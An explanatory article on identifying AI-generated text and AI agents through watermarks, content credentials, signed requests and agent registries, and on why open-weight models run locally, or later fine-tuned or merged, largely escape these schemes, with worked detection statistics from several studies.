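# Locally run open-weight models and the limits of AI watermarking and attestation

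## How are AI outputs and AI agents identified, and whose cooperation does that take?

AI identification means establishing that a text, an image or a request to a website came from an AI system, and sometimes which system or whose. The best-known methods rely on marking, in which someone adds a signal when the AI produces output or takes an action, and someone else looks for that signal later. Marking spread quickly in 2026, largely because in August the European Union's AI Act began requiring companies that offer generative AI to make its output machine-detectable. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all now watermark text in at least some of their services, according to ASCII.jp's *AIが書いた文章はバレるのか？* (2026), a Japanese overview.

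Only someone who controls a model or the software around it can add a mark. For a chatbot on a company's website, that is the company. But many capable models are free to download, and a person who runs one at home controls everything from the model to the network connection. How well marking works therefore depends on how people run their models.

### Three ways of running a model

A language model is mainly a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Separate software, called the decoder, uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

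A company that offers a closed hosted model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, keeps the weights on its servers. Users reach the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it prompts. The company runs the decoder and can see the prompts and outputs.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, gives Meta's Llama, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as examples. A company can host such a model on its own servers and sell access to it. Using it this way feels much like using a closed model. The hosting company may not have trained the model, but it runs the decoder and could log or mark the output.

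The same weights can also run locally, on hardware that the user controls. Then there is no API and normally no logging or monitoring by anyone else. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, call this "decentralized" deployment and include rented cloud machines in it. That seems right here, since the cloud provider supplies the processors but the customer chooses the software, though only a local run involves no company. Open weights do not by themselves remove any marks, but they let people run the model where nobody else can add marks.

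### Four kinds of scheme

A decoding-time watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. When several next words would do about equally well, a decoder ordinarily picks one at random. Claude's decoder instead derives the choice from a secret key and the few preceding words, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). After "The weather today was cold and", for instance, it might choose "overcast" in one passage and "grey" in another. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector with the key can test whether the choices fit the key more often than would be expected by chance. The company that runs the decoder applies the watermark, holds the key and decides who may use the detector. A positive result means that the company's model probably helped write or edit the text. It does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it does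 not identify the user.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for signed metadata records called Content Credentials, which travel with an image, video, audio file or document. Each record contains statements about where the file came from, which tools changed it and whether AI was involved, along with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. According to the C2PA explainer, the software or hardware that made or edited the file signs the record with a private key. Anyone with a compatible application can check the signature against the matching public key. C2PA says a product must pass a conformance and security evaluation before it can obtain a signing certificate that other applications will trust. A successful check shows that a recognised tool signed the record and that nobody has altered the file or its record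 since, but it does not show whether the events depicted happened.

Unlike watermarks and file credentials, which concern content, the remaining two kinds of scheme concern AI agents, programs that use a model to act on a person's behalf, for instance by browsing, buying or posting. An agent's software can sign the requests it sends to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft standard for this at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. The signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The request includes that address, and the website, or a security company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message.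 According to the draft, it does not establish who operates the agent or whether the agent is benign.

An agent registry is meant to supply some of what a bare signature lacks. It gives each agent an ID, which can carry or link to facts such as the name of the company running the agent, its certifications or earlier incidents. Agent Name Service, a draft specification, is one design. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a registration authority checks that the applicant owns an internet domain, issues certificates and records every change in a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The operator holds the agent's private key, and whoever deals with the agent does the checking. According to the project's own overview, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, this establishes only that the agent belongs to a domain, its registration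 is current, and it holds the right key. The other party must decide what the agent may do. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports two government plans, a Chinese one for a unified identity framework covering all AI agents and an Estonian one to give agents digital identities.

| Scheme | Who applies the mark | Who holds the secret key | Who checks | What a successful check proves |
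|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding-time watermark | Whoever runs the decoder | The same company | The company, and those it admits to its detector | Its model probably wrote or processed the text |
| Content Credentials | The tool that makes or edits the file | The tool or its maker | Anyone with a compatible application | A recognised tool signed the file, and nobody has changed it since |
| Signed web request | The agent's software or browsing platform | The agent's operator or the platform | The website or its security company | A key holder for a given web address signed the request |
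| Agent registry | The operator, who registers the agent | The operator | Whoever deals with the agent | The agent has a current registration tied to a domain |

The schemes can support one another. Chan and colleagues point out that a watermark contains no information about the particular AI system that produced a text, while a Content Credential can point to an agent ID. However, the schemes do not all need the same party's cooperation.

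### One product review, three ways

Suppose a language model writes a 300-word review of a coffee grinder and an agent posts it on a shop's website. A watermark would be added while the decoder chooses the review's roughly 400 tokens. The review is plain text in a web form, so there is no file to carry a Content Credential, but if the agent adds a generated photograph of the grinder, the image tool could sign the photograph. When the agent sends everything to the shop, the agent's software could sign the request. The shop could also look the agent up in a registry if the operator had registered it beforehand.

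If a current Claude model writes the review, the text is watermarked whether or not the user wants it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking all text from supported models worldwide, including text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. On some older models, the mark may be unreliable if the user changes the randomness settings. Other closed services mark less of their text. In October 2026, OpenAI applied its watermark automatically only in the EU and left it off by default in its API, ASCII.jp reported, so a ChatGPT user in Tokyo would have received unmarked text.

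If the watermark is present, a detector has a good chance of finding it in a review of this length. Desmarais reports tests of OpenAI's system, textGrain, on answers to psychology questions in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*. When the detector was set to flag one unmarked passage in a hundred by mistake, it found the watermark in about 95 percent of 400-token passages and about 80 percent of 200-token passages. But the shop probably could not run such a test. Anthropic was still offering text detection only to approved users, such as regulators, the media, researchers and certain businesses that must check their own Claude output. Its list does not include online shops in general.

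The signature on the request depends on whoever runs the agent, who may not be the one running the model. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which handles and filters traffic for many websites, opened a directory of "signed agents" whose first group included ChatGPT's agent. Lee, in *The age of agents*, describes the usual signer as the platform on which the agent browses. If the reviewer uses a hosted agent like this, the company can sign. If the reviewer instead runs a small home-made agent on a laptop and calls Claude through the API, the text carries a watermark, but the request is unsigned unless the reviewer arranges otherwise.

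If a hosting company serves an open-weight model to the same reviewer, the host runs the decoder and can watermark the text. It could use SynthID Text, which Google released as open source in 2024. But the host would use its own key, so a detector built for Claude or ChatGPT would miss the watermark in the review, and the shop would have to know which host's detector to try.

When a model runs locally, every one of these steps is left to the user. If the user skips them, the decoder draws ordinary random numbers, the image tool saves the photograph without a signature, the agent sends a plain request, and nobody registers the agent. There is then no mark to attack or remove, unless the developer trained a watermark into the weights, which is a separate technique. These four schemes give the shop no way to distinguish the resulting review from one that a customer typed into a browser. This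 situation is not unusual. Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU*, a Czech article on the EU rules, counts hundreds of freely available models that carry no marking.

A local user can still choose to identify an agent. Goose, an open-source agent that the company Block designed to run locally, was also in Cloudflare's first group. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites, so that people who run their own agents could get IDs easily. Their proposal leaves the details to later work. Such tools suit users who want websites to recognise their agents, which presumably excludes people posting fake reviews.

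### A mark that is there and a mark that is missing

The organisations behind these schemes acknowledge the limits of what can be inferred from a missing mark. Anthropic warns that text without a detectable mark may still have come from Claude. C2PA advises against judging a file's trustworthiness simply by whether it has credentials. Meunier and Major go further, saying that an unsigned request gives a website no information about the sender, including whether it is automated or human.

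The asymmetry follows from elementary probability. Let *e* be the escape share, the fraction of AI-made items in some population that arrive without a detectable mark, and let *f* be the false positive rate, the fraction of human-made items that the detector wrongly flags. Start with the odds that an item is AI-made, before anyone checks it. Then:

- finding a mark multiplies those odds by (1 − *e*) / *f*;
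- finding none multiplies them by *e* / (1 − *f*), which is close to *e* itself when false positives are rare.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of a shop's reviews are AI-written and that the false positive rate is 1 percent.

| Escape share | Chance that a marked review is AI-written | Chance that an unmarked review is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 5% |
| 50% | 98% | 34% |
| 90% | 91% | 48% |

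A watermark is strong evidence that a review is AI-written, even when nine in ten AI-written reviews escape detection. A missing watermark is informative in the top row but nearly worthless in the bottom one, where it lowers the shop's estimate of the chance that a review is AI-written only from 50 to 48 percent. The top row corresponds to OpenAI's test result only if every AI-written review came through a watermarked service and reached the shop unedited.

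A detected watermark is weaker evidence of AI authorship when AI text is rare. If only one review in a hundred is AI-written and the same detector misses 5 percent of those, about half of the reviews it flags will be human-written. Cryptographic signatures largely avoid this problem because a chance match is practically impossible. Their errors come from stolen keys, borrowed identities, and people assuming a signature proves more than it does.

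The escape share must also be measured for the population in question. It might be modest across all AI text, but it could be close to 100 percent among reviews by people who took steps to avoid identification. In that case, a missing mark barely changes the odds that a review is AI-generated.

A missing mark can become informative once nearly everyone uses one. Chan and colleagues compare this to HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic and authenticates a site's domain. No central authority enforced HTTPS. Browser makers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it until it became the norm, and popular browsers now warn users about sites without it. But website owners have a reason to obtain a certificate because they want visitors, and not everyone who runs an agent has a similar reason to mark it.

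A service can also refuse anyone who lacks a mark, rather than try to infer something from its absence. Chan and colleagues consider a telephone company that requires an agent ID before an AI system can place calls, as a response to scammers who run their own agents to avoid having an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests such a requirement could work where a business expects to deal only with agents, or deals with them only through a dedicated channel. It would be harder for the shop with the coffee grinder, which wants reviews from human customers who have no agent ID either.

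## What happens to a text watermark when the user controls the software?

A decoder can use a secret key to choose words without making any word more or less likely overall. In an example from the software blogger Sean Goedecke, a model gives "overcast" a probability of 80 percent and "grey" 20 percent. "Grey" appears about one time in five with or without a watermark.

Anthropic compares the method to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves off the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The players notice no difference, but someone who later compared the moves with pi could tell that they came from its digits.

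### Aaronson's rule

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, devised what he believes was the first scheme of this kind in autumn 2022. He never published a paper on it, but he outlined it that year in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and explained the details in an interview with Filan (2023).

Let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to a candidate token. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and these numbers look random to anyone without the key. The decoder picks the candidate with the largest *r*^(1/*p*).

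Suppose *r* is 0.7 for "overcast" and 0.3 for "grey". Then 0.7^(1/0.8) is about 0.64 and 0.3^(1/0.2) is about 0.002, so the decoder writes "overcast". After different preceding words, *r* might be 0.4 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey". The results are then about 0.32 and 0.59, so the decoder writes "grey". Because of the exponent, an unlikely word needs a high *r* to win.

It holds them back by exactly the right amount. For a random *r*, the chance that *r*^(1/*p*) is below some value *x* is the chance that *r* is below *x*^*p*, which is *x*^*p* itself. A token with probability *p* wins at the value *x* if two things happen. Its own result must land at *x*, which has probability density *p*·*x*^(*p* − 1), and every other candidate's result must be lower. The other candidates' probabilities add up to 1 − *p*, so the chance that they are all lower is *x*^(1 − *p*). Multiplying the two makes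 *x* cancel out:

*p*·*x*^(*p* − 1) × *x*^(1 − *p*) = *p*

Since *x* runs from 0 to 1, the token's total chance of winning is *p*, just as in an ordinary draw.

This is an average over all possible keys. Under a single key, the same preceding words always lead to the same choice, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same answer every time. *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), describes several later schemes that mix in fresh randomness to avoid this repetition. The added randomness weakens the signal, because the key then has less influence on each choice.

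To look for the mark, a detector recomputes *r* for every token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − *r*), which is large when *r* is close to 1. In unmarked text, the tokens are independent of the key, and each adds 1 on average. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high *r*. A token chosen from two equally likely candidates adds 1.5 on average, and one chosen from ten adds about 2.9. But a token that the model was certain of adds 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text. Anthropic's example is the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect the choice.

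The detector doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. This matters because people usually copy an answer without its prompt, and nobody can reconstruct the probabilities without it. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), Aaronson calls detection without this information the main technical problem his scheme solved. OpenAI built a working prototype at the time, but its leadership decided not to use it. He recalls that they were mostly concerned that customers would leave for a model without a watermark.

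### The tournament behind Claude's watermark

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). SynthID-Text replaces Aaronson's formula with a knockout tournament, which Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains step by step. The key and the last few tokens determine a string of random bits for every token in the vocabulary, with one bit for each round. The decoder then draws a batch of candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each round, the candidate with the higher bit for that round wins its pair, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners are paired again until one candidate is left.

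Slides by Raschka (2026) give four candidates for the word after "The weather today is cold and". "Grey" has a probability of 50 percent and the bits 1, 0, 1. "Overcast" has 30 percent and 0, 1, 0, "gloomy" has 15 percent and 0, 0, 1, and "cloudy" has 5 percent and 1, 0, 0. Three rounds need eight candidates. Suppose the decoder happens to draw "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "gloomy" once:

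| Round | Pairs | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first bit) | grey–grey, grey–overcast, overcast–overcast, grey–gloomy | grey, grey, overcast, grey |
| 2 (second bit) | grey–grey, overcast–grey | grey, overcast |
| 3 (third bit) | grey–overcast | grey |

All eight candidates came from the model's own probabilities. Averaged over keys, the bits favour no word, so "grey" still wins half the time, as it would in a single draw. But the winning words in a marked text have more 1s among their bits than chance would produce, and a detector with the key can count them. The candidates are drawn afresh each time, so the same prompt can still lead to different answers.

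Google tested the effect on quality by serving a watermarked model to some Gemini users. According to Anthropic, these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for the unmarked model. Anthropic's help page on marking gives no detection rates, so it is less clear how often the detector succeeds on Claude's output. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text. Aaronson is more optimistic about code because programmers can name variables, arrange spaces and order operations in many equivalent ways.

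### Counting green tokens

An older scheme, the green list of 2023, has statistics simple enough to work out by hand. At each step, the decoder uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, for example half and half, and raises the probability of the green ones. Unlike the two schemes above, this one changes the model's probabilities, which reduces quality somewhat but makes the watermark easier to detect.

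This difference matters to a dispute from August 2026, when the technology blogger John Gruber wrote that he could not see how word choices could carry a detectable signal without changing the meaning of the prose. His objection has some force against green lists but is much weaker against Claude's scheme because, as Aaronson replied, there was never one original text for the watermark to alter. Without the watermark, the answer would also have been picked at random from a vast number of possible answers.

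Take a passage of 200 tokens in which a detector with the key counts 130 green ones. Without a watermark, the expected number is 100, and the standard deviation is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. The usual test statistic, *z*, is the number of standard deviations between the count and the expected number:

*z* = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

An unmarked text would reach 130 green tokens only once or twice in 100,000 tries. A detector with a 1 percent false positive rate needs a *z* of 2.33, or 117 green tokens, so it would flag this passage. It would miss a 40-token comment with the same proportion of green tokens, because 26 out of 40 gives a *z* of only 1.9.

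Suppose someone downloads the same model and generates the 200 tokens on their own computer with an ordinary decoder. No key influences the choice of words, so a token is green only by chance. On average, 100 tokens are green and *z* is 0, and about 95 percent of passages have between 86 and 114 green tokens. The detector flags roughly one such passage in a hundred, the same rate at which it wrongly flags human writing.

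### Why the watermark stays behind

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues call all these methods "sampler-based" watermarks because they change how tokens are sampled and leave the neural network untouched. In a 2022 lecture, Aaronson described his scheme as "a sort of wrapper over the neural net" and counted this as an advantage, since it let him prove how many tokens a detector would need. But it also makes the watermark optional for anyone who has the weights, because they can run the model with unmodified sampling code and lose no quality.

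A user who controls the software can skip the watermark without any special skill. Google distributes SynthID Text through Transformers, a widely used open-source library for running models, as a "logits processor", a component that adjusts the model's raw scores for candidate tokens before the decoder draws one. Developers have to add it deliberately, so a user who doesn't add it generates unmarked text. Claude users don't have this option because they don't control the decoder.

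Anthropic's help page says that it applies watermarking "at the model level", which in context means that the mark appears in every product that uses the model, not that it is part of Claude's weights. On some older models, the temperature, top-p and top-k settings can disrupt the mark. All three control how the decoder draws tokens, which also suggests that the mark is added in the decoder.

Experiments by Sander and colleagues show how much watermark detection depends on the decoder, even when the weights stay the same. They generated 200-token answers with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, and set their detectors to a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. They then repeated the test with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

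| Watermark on the same model | Detected, ordinary decoding | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

The ranking deserves some caution because Meta was comparing its own scheme with its competitors'. For instance, textGrain's detection rate rose to 84 percent with the speculative method its developers recommend, though generation became slightly less efficient. The drop for SynthID-Text is still striking, since nothing about the large model had changed. With no watermark in the decoder, the expected figure in every row would be 0.1 percent.

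The separation is easier to see in image generators. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, came out in 2022 with a script that made the picture and then called a separate software library to write an invisible watermark into the pixels. Other programs can run the same weights without calling that library, so their pictures lack the watermark. Hosted image services also add marks with separate tools. OpenAI puts Google's SynthID watermark on its own generated pictures, which would hardly be possible if the watermark were part of Google's model. A program can imperceptibly adjust the pixels of a finished picture, but adjusting a finished text means changing its words, so a text watermark has to be added while the decoder is writing. In both cases the weights contain no mark unless the developer has trained one into them.

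A local user could choose to switch on a watermark, but a website would need that user's key to detect it. Sander and colleagues partly solve this problem with a scheme that merges several keys into one. A company can publish one of the merged keys so that anyone can run a weaker version of the test. Makers of local software could agree on a public key in a similar way. But anyone who knows a key can also imitate its pattern, and users could still leave the watermark off.

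Replacing watermarks with records would not help either. Aaronson considered having OpenAI store all of GPT's outputs and search them on request. He thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases but worried that the answers could reveal how other people had used the system. Such a database would also lack text from local runs, because it would contain only what the company's own servers had generated.

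### Weak marks and absent marks in OpenAI's figures

People who call watermarks easy to evade often mean that editing damages them, and OpenAI's tests of textGrain measure this kind of damage. The scheme has a budget that limits how much of the unpredictability in each word choice the key may use up. At each step, the scheme uses the key to sort the vocabulary into blocks and give each block a random score. The decoder favours high-scoring blocks as far as the budget allows, while keeping the model's probabilities intact on average. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, note that with a budget of zero the formula reduces to ordinary sampling, and the text no longer depends on the key. An ordinary decoder on a home computer also produces text that doesn't depend on the key.

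OpenAI set its detector to a target false-positive rate of 1 percent. The results below come from accounts by Desmarais, Lupa.cz, Rijo (*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, 2026) and Cybernews (*OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch*).

| Text | Share that the detector flags |
|---|---|
| Psychology answers, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Psychology answers, 200 tokens | about 80% |
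| Mathematics, recipes | substantially lower |
| European languages other than English | 42–69% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, before changes | 92% |
| The same with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same with up to 25% replaced | 17% |
| Text with no watermark | about 1% (the target) |

Mathematics and recipes, like Newton's *Principia*, are hard to watermark because they leave little choice of words. OpenAI also told users that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it had tried, including SynthID for text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. In Meta's test with ordinary decoding, textGrain and SynthID performed equally well.

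Detection falls steeply after editing because the detector uses the preceding tokens to work out what the key would have favoured at each position, so one changed word spoils the signal at its own position and the next few. Suppose the scheme looks back three tokens, as in an example from Sander and colleagues, and an editor's changes are scattered at random. A position then keeps its signal only if its own token and the three before it survive. With 10 percent of tokens replaced, about two-thirds of positions keep their signal (0.9⁴), and with 25 percent replaced, about one-third do (0.75⁴). In the green-list example, the surplus of 30 green tokens would shrink to about 20 and then to fewer than 10. The corresponding *z* values are 2.8 and 1.3, and only the first passes the 1 percent threshold.

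Some schemes tolerate editing better than others. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee consider a text of *n* tokens in which a fraction *n*^(−*a*) of positions keep the watermark after editing, while the room for choice at each position shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*b*). They prove that, as texts grow very long, a detector can find textGrain in its default form only if *a* + *b* is less than ½. Detection under Aaronson's rule requires only that 2*a* + *b* be less than 1. The two conditions are the same when *b* is zero, so textGrain is at a disadvantage only where the wording is predictable. These limits do not predict how often OpenAI's detector will succeed on a passage of ordinary length.

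An investigator can sometimes detect a watermark despite editing by testing more text. If 25 percent of the tokens in a 1,000-token document have changed in the way just described, about 547 of them will be green, compared with 500 expected by chance. That gives a *z* of 3.0, enough for the detector to flag the document, although it would probably miss a 200-token extract. Pooling several reviews from the same account can also help. More text doesn't help if it came from an unmarked local run, because about half the tokens will be green at any length and the average *z* will still be zero.

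## Can a watermark be built into the weights themselves?

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control of the decoder but still decides what the weights contain. To embed a watermark in the weights, the developer alters them before release according to a secret key, so that an ordinary decoder using ordinary random numbers produces watermarked text. The user then has no separate watermarking step to skip.

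A watermark can be built into the weights, and it works well as long as people run the model unmodified. With the best recent designs, a detector recognises more than 90% of 200-token passages. But the watermark fades when someone trains the model further, and developers can't add one to copies people already have.

A mark embedded in the weights also has to work differently from Claude's, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. The weights set the probabilities but play no part in the random draw, so an embedded mark has to make "grey" more likely in some places and less likely in others, which tends to reduce quality. Researchers usually measure the drop in quality using perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower perplexity generally means more natural prose.

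### Training a model to imitate marked text

The most widely used method is distillation, which Chenchen Gu and colleagues applied to watermarks in 2024. The developer starts with two copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed, and ordinary watermarking software raises the probabilities of its green tokens. The other, the student, processes the same text, and training adjusts its weights until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's altered ones. For example, if the key makes "grey" green after a certain word, the software might raise its probability there from 20 to 35 percent. The student learns to give "grey" about 35 percent there without any key or extra software. The developer publishes the student and keeps the key, and the original green-list detector still works.

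In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) distilled a green-list watermark into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in about four hours on four GPUs. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the watermark in 98.7 percent of the distilled model's English passages, compared with 100 percent when a decoder applied it. The model's score fell from 85.0 to 82.5 percent on a test of school mathematics and from 68.8 to 67.5 percent on a broad knowledge test.

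The student has to memorise the watermarking rule, which limits how complicated the rule can be. If the green list depends only on the preceding token, the student must learn one list for each possible token, but if it depends on the last two, the student must learn one for every possible pair. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a two-token rule in *OpenMarkX*. Given one marked and one unmarked passage, the detector would have picked the marked one 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

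OpenMarkX, a platform for testing embedded marks, includes its own method, OpenMark, which adapts the rule to what the student can learn. A small neural network uses the ten preceding words to give every candidate token a positive or negative score, much like green and red. The developer trains this network together with the student so that the student can reproduce its scores. A score of zero for every token would be the easiest pattern to learn but would leave no mark, so the training penalises scores that are too small.

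To check a text, the detector averages the network's scores for the text's tokens. It needs neither the prompt nor the language model. On Llama-3-8B, with its threshold set for 1 percent false positives, it found the mark in 92 percent of 200-token passages. In separate checks, it wrongly flagged 1.06 percent of human-written passages and 1.28 percent of unmarked passages from the same model.

### Adding a secret perturbation

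Christ and colleagues add a watermark without training the model. They add a fixed secret number, Δ, to each token's logit, which is the score the model's last layer gives the token before the software converts the scores into probabilities. They draw each Δ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *ε*. Adding Δ multiplies the token's probability by *e*^Δ, after which all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If Δ is 0.6 for "grey" and −0.4 for "overcast", "grey" rises from 20 to about 40 percent and "overcast" falls from 80 to about 60.

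The detector looks up the secret number for each distinct token in a text and adds them up. In unmarked text, the total is close to 0. In marked text, tokens with positive numbers appear more often than they otherwise would. If the model always had many equally good candidates, the average number per token would rise from 0 to *ε*². For *T* distinct tokens, the expected total would be *ε*²*T*. Chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of *ε*√*T*, so:

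*z* ≈ *ε*²*T* / (*ε*√*T*) = *ε*√*T*

With an *ε* of 0.5 and 80 distinct tokens, *z* would be about 4.5. Real text gives a weaker signal because many tokens have no good alternative. In tests on OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, the detector found the mark in at least 80 percent of responses when *ε* was 0.5 or more. The responses were about 300 tokens long, and the test left out those with fewer than 20 distinct tokens.

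Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove the mark without ruining the model. If the vocabulary has *n* tokens, we can picture the secret numbers as an arrow in *n* dimensions, about *ε*√*n* long, pointing from the original model to the published one. A detector with access to the weights measures how far a model still lies along this arrow, and this measure is about *ε*²*n* for the published model.

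Changing the model reduces the measure only to the extent that the change points back along the arrow. An adversary without the secret doesn't know that direction, so a change of length *L* typically shifts the measure by only about *εL*. Bringing the measure near zero would take a change of length roughly *εn*, which is √*n* times the length of the mark. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √*n* is about 220. The theorem's exact bound is somewhat lower, at *εn*/√(log *n*), but a change that large would still leave the model far from the original, which is how the proof defines poor quality.

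The crucial assumption is that an adversary who sees the published weights is equally uncertain about the original weights in every direction, with a bell curve of standard deviation *ε* around each published value. This excludes anyone who has the original weights or can train a comparable model. Christ and colleagues say that some such restriction is unavoidable, since a capable adversary could ignore the marked model and train another.

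The theorem about detection from text alone also assumes that the adversary changes only the last layer's biases (numbers added to its outputs) and that the text is varied enough. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models normally have no biases in that layer, so adding them would be conspicuous. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) therefore doesn't consider the mark durable on current models.

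GaussMark, by Block and colleagues, adds secret noise to a model's existing weights. Its detector calculates whether shifting those weights in the direction of the noise would make a given text more likely. If the text is independent of the noise, the resulting score follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives 1 percent false positives. Each check requires running the model on the text and then tracing part of the computation backwards, so it is much slower than counting green tokens.

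The most recent of these designs is described by Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*. It alters the unembedding matrix, the table of weights that turns the network's internal summary of the text so far into a logit for each token. The alteration is the product of three matrices:

- The first rearranges the summaries so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.
- The second uses the rearranged summary to select among 254 green lists, often blending several.
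- The third raises the logits of the tokens on the selected lists.

Multiplying the matrices gives one matrix of the same shape as the original, so the published model has no extra part that would stand out. Because the choice of list depends on meaning, much of the watermark also survives rewording. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found at least 99 percent of unedited 200-token passages from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. After another model paraphrased the passages, the detector still found 91 percent of those from Llama-2-7B and 79 percent of those from Mistral-7B.

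The watermark slightly reduces fluency and makes detection more demanding. In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 13.1 to 15.9. The detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original, so it has to run the model on every text it checks. Typical scores for unmarked text also vary with the source, so the developer can't calculate a false positive rate that holds for all human writing and has to measure it on samples.

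### What happens when people change the model

Gloaguen and colleagues say an embedded watermark should preserve quality, survive edits to the text and be hard for outsiders to notice. They add durability to these familiar requirements. It should survive the changes people ordinarily make to a model after its release, mostly without trying to remove the watermark. They may quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller computer. They may also fine-tune it by training it further on material of their choice, or merge it with a related model by blending the two sets of weights.

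The tests used Llama-2-7B, with 100 passages of 200 tokens for each change. The table gives the share of passages detected at a false positive rate of 5 percent. "Light" fine-tuning trains small add-on matrices (a method called LoRA), while "full" fine-tuning adjusts all the weights.

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
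| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Light fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Quantization does little damage to the watermark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Full fine-tuning on general text does the most damage, presumably because it teaches the model the word frequencies of unmarked writing. The figures for later training on mathematics somewhat overstate how well the watermark survives, because they come from tests on news text. The watermark faded faster on mathematical text.

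Newer designs hold up better, though none solves the problem. OpenMark's training estimates which change to the weights would weaken the mark most and makes the student model less sensitive to that change. Scharff and colleagues instead simulate a merge with the original, unmarked model at every training step. The next table shows how well the newest marks survive further training.

| Design and model | Later training | Text tested | False positive rate | Detected before | Detected after |
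|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMark, Llama-3-8B | Mathematics, 300 steps | Web text | 5% | 99% | 70% |
| OpenMark, Llama-3-8B | Mathematics, 1,500 steps | Web text | 5% | 99% | 37% |
| OpenMark, Llama-3-8B | Mathematics, 1,500 steps | Web text | 1% | 92% | 17% |
| Merge-resistant distillation, Llama-3.1-8B | German, two passes through the data | English | 1% | 98% | 34% |
| Merge-resistant distillation, Llama-3.1-8B | German, two passes through the data | German | 1% | 99% | 17% |
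| OpenStamp, Llama-2-7B | Following instructions, one pass | News text | 1% | at least 99% | 100% |
| OpenStamp, Llama-2-7B | Following instructions, one pass | Answers to instructions | 1% | not given | 70% |
| OpenStamp, Mistral-7B | Following instructions, one pass | Answers to instructions | 1% | not given | 45% |

OpenMark's 70 and 37 percent compare with at most 48 and 23 percent for the earlier methods that Xue and colleagues put through the same training. OpenStamp's perfect score on news text came from an experiment that used light fine-tuning and left the matrix that carries the mark unchanged, so it is less impressive than it looks. Bakshi and colleagues also ran a harsher test, training the models on about 60 million tokens of web text. Detection declined for OpenStamp and all three rival methods, although OpenStamp stayed ahead. The lower scores on answers to instructions matter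 more in practice, because people mostly use these models to answer instructions.

Protection against one kind of change doesn't necessarily carry over to another. When Scharff and colleagues merged a German specialist and a mathematics specialist in equal parts, their method raised detection on German text from 22 to 70 percent. But after ordinary fine-tuning on German, detection on English text was 34 percent with their method and 35 percent with standard distillation.

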